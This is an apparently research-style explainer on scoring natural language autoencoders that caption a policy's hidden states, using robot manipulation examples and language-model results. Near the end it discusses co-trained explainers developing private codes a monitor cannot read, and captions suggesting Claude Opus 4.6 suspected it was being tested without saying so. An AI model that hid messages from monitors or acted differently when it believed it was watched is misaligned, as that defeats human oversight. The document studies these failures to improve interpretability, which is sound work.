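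A high score also does not show what kind of information the caption carries. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, one NLA variant for the language model Qwen3-8B reads hidden states from 12 consecutive positions and reaches an FVE of about 0.8. The researchers also trained a reconstruction model on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no caption, and it reached 0.64. An explainer could therefore get most of that score by copying the end of the text. This variant's captions do tend to copy, repeating an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA.

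### What a low score leaves open

If a pair trained on π0.5's action expert reaches an FVE of only 0.30 and its captions never mention the basket, the policy may still encode the basket's location.

The chosen state may not contain information about the basket, since closing the gripper doesn't depend on it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) calls this a storage gap and finds signs of one in a published NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Probes on the hidden states recovered specific facts about the text with a chance-corrected accuracy of about 6%, compared with 18% for the text's general meaning.

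Alternatively, the state may contain the information but the explainer may fail to report it, which Dingeto calls a readout gap. To measure this, Dingeto generated synthetic texts from a template, so the correct content was known. For some of the details, probes were correct 55–72% of the time, but the captions were correct only 15–26% of the time.

Some information is also hard to put into words. A caption can convey "the basket is to the right", but giving the exact wrist orientation at each of the next 50 movements would take a long list of numbers. The action expert also starts from random noise, and no short description can reproduce the part of the state that depends on it. Even an ideal explainer might therefore fall well short of an FVE of 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that language models may be unable to verbalize some information, such as the trigger for an implanted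 backdoor, even when other tools can detect it.

The reconstruction model can also lose information that the caption contains. For example, it might produce nearly the same vector whether the caption says the basket is 20 cm or 30 cm away. Dingeto found that reconstruction can be quite insensitive to changes in the caption. In a control that added candidate topics to captions and ranked the topics by reconstruction score, the correct topic ranked first only 28% of the time, although the state was known to encode it.

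A researcher could narrow down the cause by training a probe to predict the basket's position from the original states. If the probe succeeds on those states and the captions give the correct position, but the probe fails on the rebuilt states, the reconstruction model is probably the cause. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the state might encode the position in a way that a simple probe can't read.

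### Variance is not importance

FVE weights each part of the state by its variance, regardless of how the policy uses it.

As *Mamba-based Selective State Space Modeling Improves the Accuracy-Complexity Tradeoff* (2026) describes, SmolVLA, a VLA with a flow-matching action expert, outputs the same kind of seven-number action as OpenVLA, with one number for the gripper. Suppose that a similar policy represents the gripper command along a single direction of its hidden state, and that this direction accounts for 0.01 of the total variance of 0.80. If the round trip loses the command entirely, the squared error rises by 0.01 and FVE falls by

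0.01/0.80 = 0.0125

The FVE falls from 0.70 to 0.6875, which would be easy to overlook in a training curve. But the rebuilt state no longer contains the difference between "close the gripper" and "keep it open", so a robot acting on it might never pick up the can.

The lighting in the room might account for 0.20 of the variance and have almost no effect on the robot's movement. A caption that gets the lighting right would then improve FVE by 0.20, twenty times as much as one that gets the gripper right.

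Training has the same bias, because the explainer's reward comes from the same squared error. In the example with four sampled captions, the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.112, so mentioning the gripper command correctly would raise a caption's advantage by only about 0.09, compared with gaps of 0.9 between neighbouring captions. The explainer could still learn to mention the gripper over many updates, but training rewards describing the lighting much more strongly. Robots running on averaged hidden states failed despite high reconstruction scores, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

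### Do captions become more informative as FVE rises?

For language models, captions generally become more informative as the reconstruction score rises, at least early in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the captions on five evaluations with known answers as joint training raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from about 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. One evaluation tests whether the captions can be used to identify properties of the original text, and another whether they can be used to pick the real continuation from several options. A third uses about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks either the correct option every time or a wrong option every time, and tests whether the captions reveal which.

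Scores on the five evaluations improved with FVE for all three Claude models, but some of the gains were small. On the classification evaluation, joint training raised the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 from 83% after the warm start to 86%, which removed less than a fifth of the remaining errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may not be in the chosen state, it may be hard to verbalize, or the evaluation may be noisy. They also point out that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five, so the evaluations are mainly useful for comparing NLAs.

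FVE is harder to interpret across different target models, because a higher FVE on one model doesn't imply more informative captions than a lower FVE on another. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. Opus's states may be harder to reconstruct but contain more of the information the evaluations test for.

Lek and colleagues used a stricter test on three open language models. They paired texts that share most of their words but imply different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model then answered a question like "Who lent the book?" from the caption alone. The researchers compared the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer when given the right caption with the probability it assigned when given the other text's caption. The log of the ratio between the two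 rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Most of that increase came from the wrong caption becoming more misleading. The benefit of the right caption over no caption grew only from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49. The captions became more specific to their own texts, but the headline figure overstates how much more a reader learns from them. The share of unsupported claims rose along with FVE, so better reconstruction did not mean more reliable captions.

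With longer training, FVE can keep rising while the captions become less useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* followed 12 training runs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds each. Results on all the evaluations improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the captions got worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem without writing out the steps, and which era a passage of prose came from. The paper suggests that because captions have limited space, training may replace details that contribute little to reconstruction with others that contribute more. For most of training, however, the captions kept getting better at revealing a word that the model had learned to conceal.

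The checkpoint with the highest FVE may not produce the most useful captions, so someone training a robot version should also track a few questions with known answers, such as whether the gripper is holding the can.

### Other ways to score the round trip

Researchers have published results with two alternatives, centered cosine and retrieval. A third, weighting the error by its effect on the robot's action, is still a proposal.

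Dingeto's centered cosine corrects for the fact that hidden states from the same model tend to point in similar directions. It compares the average cosine between each state and its reconstruction with the average for mismatched pairs, called the floor:

r̃ = (cos(h, R(c)) − floor)/(1 − floor)

In the soup-can example, a squared error of 0.24 corresponds to a cosine of 0.88 if the rebuilt states also have length one. With a floor of 0.20, the centered cosine is (0.88 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.85. FVE for the same reconstructions is 0.70, so the two scores are not interchangeable. When the floor equals the average cosine between two random states, as it does here, FVE is always twice as far below a perfect score of 1 as the centered cosine is.

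The centered cosine is as insensitive to small but important details as FVE is. The published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84, yet Dingeto detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of the specific claims in its captions. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some real effects.

Retrieval instead measures how often the rebuilt state is closer to its original than to any other candidate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) applies this test to a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using one hidden state from each of 40 conversations. The rebuilt state was closest to the correct original 95.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, captions must carry at least about 4.8 bits to reach that accuracy. Unlike the 0.87-bit bound, this one does not require assuming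 that the states are Gaussian.

But 4.8 bits is very little for a caption of several sentences, and a retrieval test can be easy to pass. When another language model changed a claim in each caption, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", retrieval still succeeded 94.9% of the time because the rest of the caption was enough to identify the conversation.

For a robot policy, the test's difficulty would depend on the candidates. It should be easy to tell a soup-can state from one recorded while the robot folds a towel. A more useful test would draw all the candidates from moments just before a grasp, with the same objects on the table, and vary only whether the gripper is about to close. The caption would then have to convey that detail to do better than chance.

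A third possibility is to weight each error by how much it changes the movement. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the hidden state into a change in the policy's action. An action-weighted FVE would be

1 − E‖J(h − R(c))‖² / E‖J(h − h̄)‖²

In the gripper example, if a change along the gripper direction affects the action ten times as much as an equal change in any other direction, squared errors in that direction count 100 times as much. The gripper direction's variance of 0.01 then contributes 1.00, and everything else contributes 0.79. Losing the gripper command would now lower the score by 1.00/1.79, or about 0.56, instead of 0.0125.

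Published work on robot policies contains tools that could help build such a score. A researcher could apply the action readout from *Encoded but Not in Control* to the original and rebuilt states and compare the two actions directly, without the approximation in *J*. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) freezes a model's visual representation and trains a probe to predict the next chunk of movements from it. A researcher could train the same kind of probe on original hidden states and test it on rebuilt ones.

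An action-weighted score would have to combine centimetres of translation, degrees of rotation and changes in the gripper command, which have no natural common scale. It would also undervalue information that the robot needs only later. Just before the grasp, the basket's position may have almost no effect on the next second of movement, so a caption could omit it with little effect on the score. Letting the policy continue the task from rebuilt states would test more directly whether such omissions matter.

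## Separating what the state adds from what the intent and the scene already give

An explainer given the intent "put the soup can in the basket" can write "The robot is reaching for the soup can, and the basket is nearby" without using the hidden state. In a recording of a successful attempt, that caption will probably be true, and it may also score well. Hidden states from the same part of a task tend to be alike, so a reconstruction model can rebuild much of the state from the intent alone.

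The camera image causes a similar problem. A researcher learns very little about the policy from a caption that describes only what anyone could see in the video.

### Two designs for the reconstruction model

The reconstruction model that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for language models reads only the caption. If a robot version kept this design, the reconstruction model could get the intent only from the caption, and training would usually reward the explainer for copying the intent into the caption. Captions have limited space, so the copied words could displace details such as whether the gripper is about to close.

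In the alternative design, the reconstruction model receives both the caption *c* and the intent *g*, so the explainer gets a higher reward only for adding something the intent doesn't specify.

This second design may make the captions harder to read alone, because "open, about to close" is enough when the reconstruction model's input already includes the fact that the robot is picking up a can. The headline FVE is also no longer evidence about the captions, since the intent would give even an empty caption a positive score.

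### A score for what the caption adds

Let *B*(*g*) be the best prediction of the hidden state from the intent alone. For squared error, this is the average of all the states that share the intent. The conditional score compares the full round trip with that prediction:

1 − E‖h − R(c, g)‖² / E‖h − B(g)‖²

A score of 0 means the caption adds nothing to the intent, and 1 means it supplies everything the intent leaves open.

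In the soup-can test, guessing the mean state gave an error of 0.80 and the round trip gave 0.24, for an FVE of 0.70. The instruction is the same throughout that test, so it can't improve on the mean. Suppose the intent is instead the current subgoal, such as "pick up the soup can" or "move it over the basket", and that *B* has an error of 0.32 (also an invented figure). Then

conditional score = 1 − 0.24/0.32 = 0.25

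The subgoal alone lowers the error by 0.48, and the caption lowers it by another 0.08. A pair with empty captions could have reached an FVE of 0.60.

A poorly trained *B* inflates the conditional score. If *B* had an error of 0.40, the same captions would score 0.40 instead of 0.25. When there are only a few subgoals, *B* can be a table of the average state for each one. For free-form instructions, a researcher could train a second copy of the reconstruction model on the intent alone, with the same data and amount of training.

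*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses a closely related problem in language models. Researchers often train one probe on a hidden state and another on a simpler baseline, such as the identity of the word, then subtract the second score from the first. The difference can hide what the state adds. Suppose a state encodes a word's part of speech only in the rare cases where the word doesn't determine it. A probe on that state would do worse than a probe on the word, even though the state contains the information the word lacks. Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline and the state together, and another on the baseline and a vector of zeros, then subtract the second score from the first.

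The same mistake is possible with captions. Suppose a caption describes the gripper but omits the subgoal, and a reconstruction model that reads only the caption has an error of 0.45. Comparing this with *B* gives 1 − 0.45/0.32, or about −0.41, even if adding the gripper details to the subgoal would have reduced the error. A researcher who used the caption-only design to train a pair should therefore train a separate reconstruction model for this evaluation that sees both inputs.

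The correction can change a conclusion. In the language model RoBERTa, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the information not available from the word embeddings lasted much deeper into the network.

### Shuffled labels

A powerful reader can also get a good score by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag. Every occurrence of "dog" might be tagged as a preposition. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

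A linear probe and a small neural network predicted the real tags from the language model ELMo's hidden states almost equally well, with accuracies of 97.2% and 97.3%. On random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. The neural network's selectivity, the gap between its two accuracies, was therefore only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. An explainer with billions of parameters has far more capacity to memorize than either.

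Low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe learned the task itself, however. The prompt-based probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, although another of the paper's tests had suggested that the probe was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe, since the hidden states may also make those labels easy to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids the comparison with random labels by measuring how compactly the real labels can be transmitted using the hidden states, in a way that penalizes complex probes.

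Tests of a robot policy's hidden states need to control for the intent. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control in language models that could be adapted for this. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC measures ranking accuracy, and chance is 0.5.

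The robot version would shuffle the label "about to close the gripper" among states with the same subgoal. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only how common that label is under each subgoal. Consecutive moments in a rollout are nearly identical, so the shuffle should move whole sequences of labels between rollouts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for Transformer and Mamba networks trained on synthetic tasks.

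The same check works for captions. A researcher can shuffle them among states with the same subgoal and retrain the reconstruction model. The shuffled captions can convey the subgoal but nothing else about the individual state, so the error should return to 0.32. A clearly lower error would suggest that *B* was too weak, or that the shuffle mostly exchanged captions between states from the same scene.

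### A caption written from the camera image

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether models that describe hidden states add anything to the original input. They studied two methods, Patchscopes and LIT, on the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a language model's prompt without further training, while LIT trains a language model to answer questions about the states. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

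The researchers gave an ordinary copy of each language model the original text and the question, with no hidden states. On Llama, the copy averaged 64% accuracy, matching LIT and well above Patchscopes' 38%. On Ministral, it reached 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. The researchers then trained a model to recover the input text from the hidden states. Answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most tasks, so LIT could have succeeded by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls a similar problem text inversion and attributes many of activation oracles' apparent successes to it.

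A matching baseline for the soup can would use a vision-language model that receives the camera image and the intent but never the hidden state. It would write captions of the same length, and a reconstruction model would learn to rebuild the states from them. Suppose this gives an error of 0.26. The explainer's 0.24 is then only slightly better:

1 − 0.24/0.26 ≈ 0.08

For a fair comparison, the scene-caption writer should go through the same joint training as the explainer. Otherwise the explainer has an advantage unrelated to the hidden state, because it has learned which details its reconstruction model can use.

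The baseline has to be a caption, because the full image would be too strong. OpenVLA's own layers, for instance, can rebuild the states at its image and instruction tokens exactly from the image and the instruction, so no caption could add anything by that standard. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point with an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the original even though a reader without the key can't use it. A researcher can test whether access to the hidden state helps an explainer write a more informative caption of a given length.

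If the scene captions do equally well, the explainer's captions may still be true of the state, but the researcher could have written them from the video. Chalnev raises a related difficulty in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. An explainer that recognizes an arithmetic problem from the hidden state can solve it while writing, so a correct answer in the caption doesn't show that the state contained the answer. Likewise, an explainer that recognizes a gripper around a can could infer that the gripper will close.

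The most useful test cases are moments when the policy encodes the scene incorrectly. If a gripper closes short of a bowl because the policy encoded the bowl as closer than it is, a scene caption should give the bowl's real position, while an explainer that reads the state should give the encoded one. Such moments are probably too rare to affect an average over ordinary rollouts, so they need a separate score.

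Li and colleagues built a language-model test with a similar purpose. They invented people, trained a target model on their biographies, and tested whether readers that hadn't seen the biographies could answer questions about those people. When the facts matched stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. When both the names and the attributes were invented, LIT and Patchscopes scored 0% on every question.

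These failures may have occurred partly because the facts were hard to read from the target's states by any method. On a larger set of invented people, a linear probe on those states averaged only about 25%. But the readers also supplied facts the target didn't have. In one experiment, only the reader had learned the invented biographies, and LIT still answered 12–45% of questions correctly. Lucky guesses probably explain part of that, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers.

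A robot version could train the policy on an arbitrary habit that the scene doesn't reveal. For example, every demonstration of "put the can away" could end at the left-hand drawer, even though the table has two identical drawers. The explainer would not be trained on any of these demonstrations. If its captions named the left-hand drawer much more often than chance before the arm turned toward it, the hidden state would be the likely source.

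### Swapping the intent and the state

Swap tests change one of the explainer's inputs and keep the other fixed. Suppose the explainer writes "about to close on the soup can" for the soup-can state. A researcher can keep that state and change the intent to "put the milk carton in the basket", or keep the soup-can intent and use a state from a milk-carton rollout.

| Test | A claim in the caption changes | The claim stays the same |
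|---|---|---|
| Same state, new intent | The intent influenced the claim | The claim doesn't depend on the intent |
| Same intent, new state | The state influenced the claim | The claim doesn't depend on the state |

The researcher should check each claim in a caption separately. If changing the intent changes the caption to "about to close on the milk carton", the object came from the intent, but "about to close" may still have come from the state. To test that, the researcher can substitute a state recorded with the gripper already closed. Explainers sample their captions, so each comparison needs many captions per pair to separate the effect of the swap from ordinary variation.

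A hidden state from another rollout may also reflect differences in lighting, arm position and table layout. A cleaner test puts both objects on the table and runs the policy from the same image under two instructions, so the image can't cause any difference between the captions. The difference could still come from a trace of the instruction in the hidden state, especially at an instruction token, and that wouldn't show that the policy had chosen which object to grasp.

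In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the hidden states at image tokens contain nothing from the instruction, so they can be used to check the test itself. If an explainer reliably names the requested object when given one of these states at the start of a rollout, before the arm's movement reveals the object, the explainer must be using the intent.

An explainer may handle mismatched inputs badly because the state and the intent nearly always agree in ordinary training data, so it can learn to rely on whichever is easier to read. Training could include some false intents or leave the intent out at random. If the reconstruction model received the same false intent, a caption that corrected it would greatly reduce the reconstruction error, so training would reward the explainer for reporting the disagreement.

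### Intents that leak the future

An intent label based on what the robot did next can make captions look like early warnings drawn from the hidden state. If the label just before the grasp is "knock over the soup can", the explainer can predict the accident without using the state. On a running robot, nobody could supply that label before the accident.

The leak also affects the scores. The hidden state partly encodes the coming movements, so a label based on those movements helps predict the state. Copying the label into the caption can therefore raise FVE in the caption-only design. The conditional score can fall, because *B* now gets that information from the label and the caption gets no credit for it.

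A simulator makes the leak easy to test. The researcher saves the simulation just before the grasp and runs it forward twice, nudging the can in one run. The saved hidden state is identical in both runs, but the labels differ. If the explainer's captions also differ, the difference came from events after the save. The simplest fix is to use an intent that existed when the state was saved, such as the user's instruction or the subtask π0.5 had generated.

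### INDI: changing a policy's own intent

*Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) uses future-based labels in training but doesn't need them when the robot is running. It introduces Intention Distillation (INDI), which trains a VLA to form an explicit intent inside its action expert. During training, a separate vision-language model sees the current image, the instruction, a summary of the robot's actions and a video of about the next 1.6 seconds. The policy learns to predict that model's hidden states from its own current image, instruction and joint readings, so the recovered intent can't reflect an accident that those inputs give no sign of.

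INDI has no NLA-style explainer or reconstruction model. Its interventions change the policy's own intent vectors and show how the policy uses its intent, whereas a swap test on an explainer shows where the claims in a caption come from.

In one of these interventions, Lee and colleagues tested how well the policy predicts the camera image at the end of the 1.6 seconds. They measured how often the image features it outputs were closest to those of the correct final image, using about 10,000 held-out segments. The correct image ranked first 72.6% of the time with the recovered intent, 59.1% with the intent replaced by zeros, and 41.8% with an intent from another task.

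The 59.1% with the intent vector set to zeros approximates a scene-only baseline. Much of the prediction doesn't need the intent, presumably because a table looks similar 1.6 seconds later. The baseline is imperfect because a vector of zeros is unusual input for this policy and may disrupt it. The further drop with the wrong intent shows that the vector's content matters as well as its presence.

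In a related test, the candidates included the correct final image and one from the task whose intent the researchers had inserted. The policy's prediction matched the inserted task's image in 78.6% of cases and the original in 0.1%, as expected when a prediction follows the intent over the scene. An explainer that behaved the same way in a swap test would explain the hidden state poorly.

Lee and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn the recovered intent into a sentence about the purpose of the movement. On F1, which combines precision and recall, it scored 0.693 for naming the right objects and 0.432 for the right verbs. Decoding from a second set of vectors, which the policy had learned to align with a written statement of purpose, scored only 0.314 and 0.195. Without a comparison to a decoder that sees only the instruction, the 0.693 doesn't show how much the intent vectors add, because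 an instruction like "put the spoon on the towel" already names both objects.

The policy depends on these vectors, since replacing them with zeros cut its success rate on four simulated tasks from 85.5% to 45.5%. That makes an INDI policy a good test case for an explainer. A researcher could insert another task's intent into the policy, record a hidden state from a later layer, and give the explainer the original instruction. The camera image and the instruction would both still match the original task, so a caption that described the inserted task would have to come from the hidden state.

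## Why a caption can rebuild a state and still misdescribe it

Even if a swap test shows that the claim "about to close" in a caption comes from the hidden state and not from the intent, the claim could still be false. Training rewards a caption for helping the reconstruction model rebuild the state, and a false claim can sometimes help as much as a true one.

### Identifying a state and describing it

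Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld make this argument about language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They distinguish identifying a state (giving enough information to pick it out from other states) from describing what it does in the network. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him without knowing what he did that night.

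The argument runs as follows:

1. Reconstruction rewards a caption for identifying the state.
2. A caption can identify a state while saying false things about it.
3. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the caption is faithful.

The first premise follows from the training objective, which has no term for truth.

Šekrst and Geld illustrate the second premise with an imagined caption that links a state to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The listed words alone may be enough to identify the state. Replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt vector.

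The first premise needs a qualification, because what a state does is sometimes what distinguishes it from other states. For example, two robot states may come from the same scene, one just before the gripper closes and one just before the arm withdraws. The phrase "about to close" helps to tell the two states apart, so training rewards it. Šekrst and Geld accept this in a footnote, so their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to the describing part of a caption is too strong. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that training rewards words for where they move the vector, whether or not the words are true.

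### A private code about a drawer

Captions could be entirely false without lowering the FVE. In an invented example, a robot is working at a table that has no drawer. The explainer writes "The drawer is open" whenever the gripper is closed, and "The drawer is shut" whenever the gripper is open. The reconstruction model learns to turn the first sentence into the average closed-gripper state and the second into the average open-gripper state. It would produce the same two vectors from true captions about the gripper, so the FVE would be the same.

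The same holds for any code that replaces each caption *c* with a different caption π(*c*). If the reconstruction model learns to reverse the replacement, the error doesn't change:

E‖h − R(π⁻¹(π(c)))‖² = E‖h − R(c)‖²

Reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't favor plain English over the drawer code. But a pair of models that starts with plain English can't easily switch to the code, because if only the explainer began writing about drawers, the reconstruction model would still decode the words in their old sense and the error would rise.

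### What ties words to their ordinary meanings

Beyond that obstacle, someone defending the method could point out that the warm start trains both models to use words in their usual senses, and that the reconstruction model begins as a language model that has already learned what "drawer" means.

The KL penalty also discourages the explainer from abandoning those senses. Suppose that after the warm start the explainer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing "The drawer is open" for a closed-gripper state. Writing it every time would add ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, of KL divergence. At the penalty weight of 0.01 used in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, this would lower the explainer's objective by about 0.09, ignoring how GRPO rescales rewards. The code doesn't improve the reconstruction, so no gain in reward offsets the penalty.

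The penalty does much less to prevent false details that already sound likely. If the can on the table contains tomatoes, a caption with "soup can" barely increases the KL divergence and may rebuild the state nearly as well as an accurate one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their language-model NLAs by rewriting the captions and measuring how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing the captions, translating them into French and reordering their points caused only small drops, which didn't grow over training. Compressing a caption to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered FVE much more, but those rewrites also remove information.

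Dingeto found a similar pattern in the released pair for Qwen2.5-7B. Captions kept 89% of the centered cosine when paraphrased, 85% when their function words were masked, and only 4% when their content words were masked.

These results are good evidence against a code hidden in spelling, punctuation or the order of points, but much weaker evidence against one like the drawer code, because paraphrasing or translating a caption preserves its false meaning. A reconstruction model that has learned to associate "The drawer is open" with a closed gripper would probably do the same with "Le tiroir est ouvert".

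### Themes are more reliable than details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested which claims are true by applying the Opus 4.6 NLA to ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each caption and compared them with the text. Haiku made some mistakes, but the overall pattern was clear. Claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about details such as names or quotations. Even the false claims were usually related to the passage. For example, the caption for a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't include.

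The researchers captioned the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token also appeared in the captions for earlier tokens. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. The researchers now read captions mainly for themes and repeated claims.

This advice would help less with a robot. Looking for repeated claims filters out errors that vary between captions, but a pair using the drawer code would put the same false claim in every caption while the gripper stayed closed. Consecutive hidden states in a rollout are also nearly identical, so agreement between their captions is little independent evidence that they are right.

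In another test, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the researchers consider the reconstruction model only a weak check on individual claims.

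Šekrst and Geld think the reconstruction model responds to closeness rather than truth. A nearly correct claim moves the vector toward the right region, and true claims help most because they are usually the closest. The results fit this explanation. They also suggest that private codes are not widespread in this NLA, because if it relied heavily on them, deleting its false claims should have done as much damage as deleting its true ones.

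### Starting from false captions

If the warm start keeps captions truthful, a warm start on false captions should produce false ones. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested this on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used Anthropic's released training code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and changed only the captions Claude wrote for the warm start. In one condition, they asked Claude for statements related to the text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

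To measure plausibility, Claude Opus 4.8 split the captions for 1,000 new texts into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1 against the text, skipping any it couldn't check. "Plausible" therefore means true of the text, since there is no known correct description of the hidden state to compare the caption with.

| Warm-start captions | FVE before and after joint training | Plausible claims before and after |
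|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The pair of models that started from false captions ended with nearly the same FVE as the ordinary pair, although 99.3% of the statements in its captions were implausible. Joint training also made the ordinary pair's captions less plausible.

The reconstruction may have relied mostly on a few correct fragments of the caption. If so, most of the false claims had little effect. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when everything else was false, and a pair trained only on the part of the caption about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may have varied with the text in a consistent way that the reconstruction model learned to decode. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

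In another condition, Claude ended every caption with the same sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Joint training removed it within 100 rounds. The sentence took up part of the 150-token limit and, because it never changed, carried no information about the state. Training therefore removes words that don't help rebuild the state, but it can keep false words that do.

Unsupported claims rose along with FVE in the three runs by Lek and colleagues, which used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, checked each claim against the original text. By the end of the runs, 78–84% of the claims were unsupported, compared with 76–93% for four pairs that Anthropic had released. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the Qwen caption gave several invented names instead.

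Even so, the captions from the released pairs were informative. A judge that saw only the captions correctly answered 79–86% of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, and picked the real continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time. These captions identify the text well but get most of its details wrong, a combination that Šekrst and Geld say reconstruction allows.

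By contrast, Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as its Claude NLAs trained. No published experiment explains the difference. The Claude captions were longer, at about 500 tokens compared with a limit of 150, and the two groups used different judges.

Model size may also matter. In Lek and colleagues' evaluation, 93% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B pair were unsupported, compared with 76% for Gemma-3-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, about 64% of thematic claims, 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details were true, even though its FVE was only 0.61. But a lower rate of false claims in larger models doesn't explain why the rate rises during training in one case and stays flat in another. Finding out would require using the same judge on checkpoints from both small and large pairs.

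A robot version may behave more like the small pairs, given the size of π0.5's backbone.

### Changing one claim at a time

Deleting a claim tests whether its words matter to the reconstruction. Replacing it with a false alternative tests whether the reconstruction depends on what the words assert. Dingeto did this with 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model made the smallest edit that would change one claim, and the reconstruction model then read both versions. A claim counted as grounded if the edit lowered the centered cosine r̃ by more than a threshold τ:

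r̃(original caption) − r̃(edited caption) > τ

The earlier figure of about 2% is for a threshold of 0.05, while thresholds of 0.02 and 0.10 gave 4.2% and 1.6%. The results also depended heavily on the quality of the edits. One language model changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of cases, and its oversized edits made about seven times as many claims look grounded. Dingeto therefore used Gemma-4-12B, which made valid edits 99.3% of the time. Even allowing for effects the test misses, most of the specific claims probably have little effect on this pair's reconstructions, so they aren't a private code either.

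Private codes did appear in a simpler setting. Dingeto trained small transformers on stories built from templates, so every detail was known, and trained explainers and reconstruction models on their hidden states. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The caption put her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored a centered cosine of 0.94. The reconstruction model was relying on the false words, since changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" by 0.11, while changing "Mia", which was true, lowered it by only 0.01.

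All five standard training runs developed codes like this, even though the explainers had started from correct descriptions. Dingeto gave the captions to an independent reconstruction model that had never trained on them. In the coded parts of the captions, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The codes worked only between models that had trained together. One code used a detail that came later in the story than the recorded hidden state, so the state couldn't have contained it.

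The stories use only a few dozen words for the details that vary, so a code probably forms more easily there than in ordinary English. Still, the experiment shows that a truthful warm start doesn't always prevent a code. Someone building a robot version could run the same check by training a second reconstruction model on captions written by people. If the explainer's captions worked much better with its original reconstruction model than with the second, the researcher should look for claims like "The drawer is open" that only the original model can use.

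### Claims about what the model is doing

These tests cover claims about the input, which researchers can compare with the original text. Claims about the model's plans or beliefs are harder to check.

Captions for Opus 4.6 sometimes suggested that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such captions more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the evaluations more realistic. Šekrst and Geld agree that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. But the results would be the same if that state represented an artificial-sounding prompt or a benchmark's format. The robot caption "The policy is unsure of its grasp" could similarly track dim lighting.

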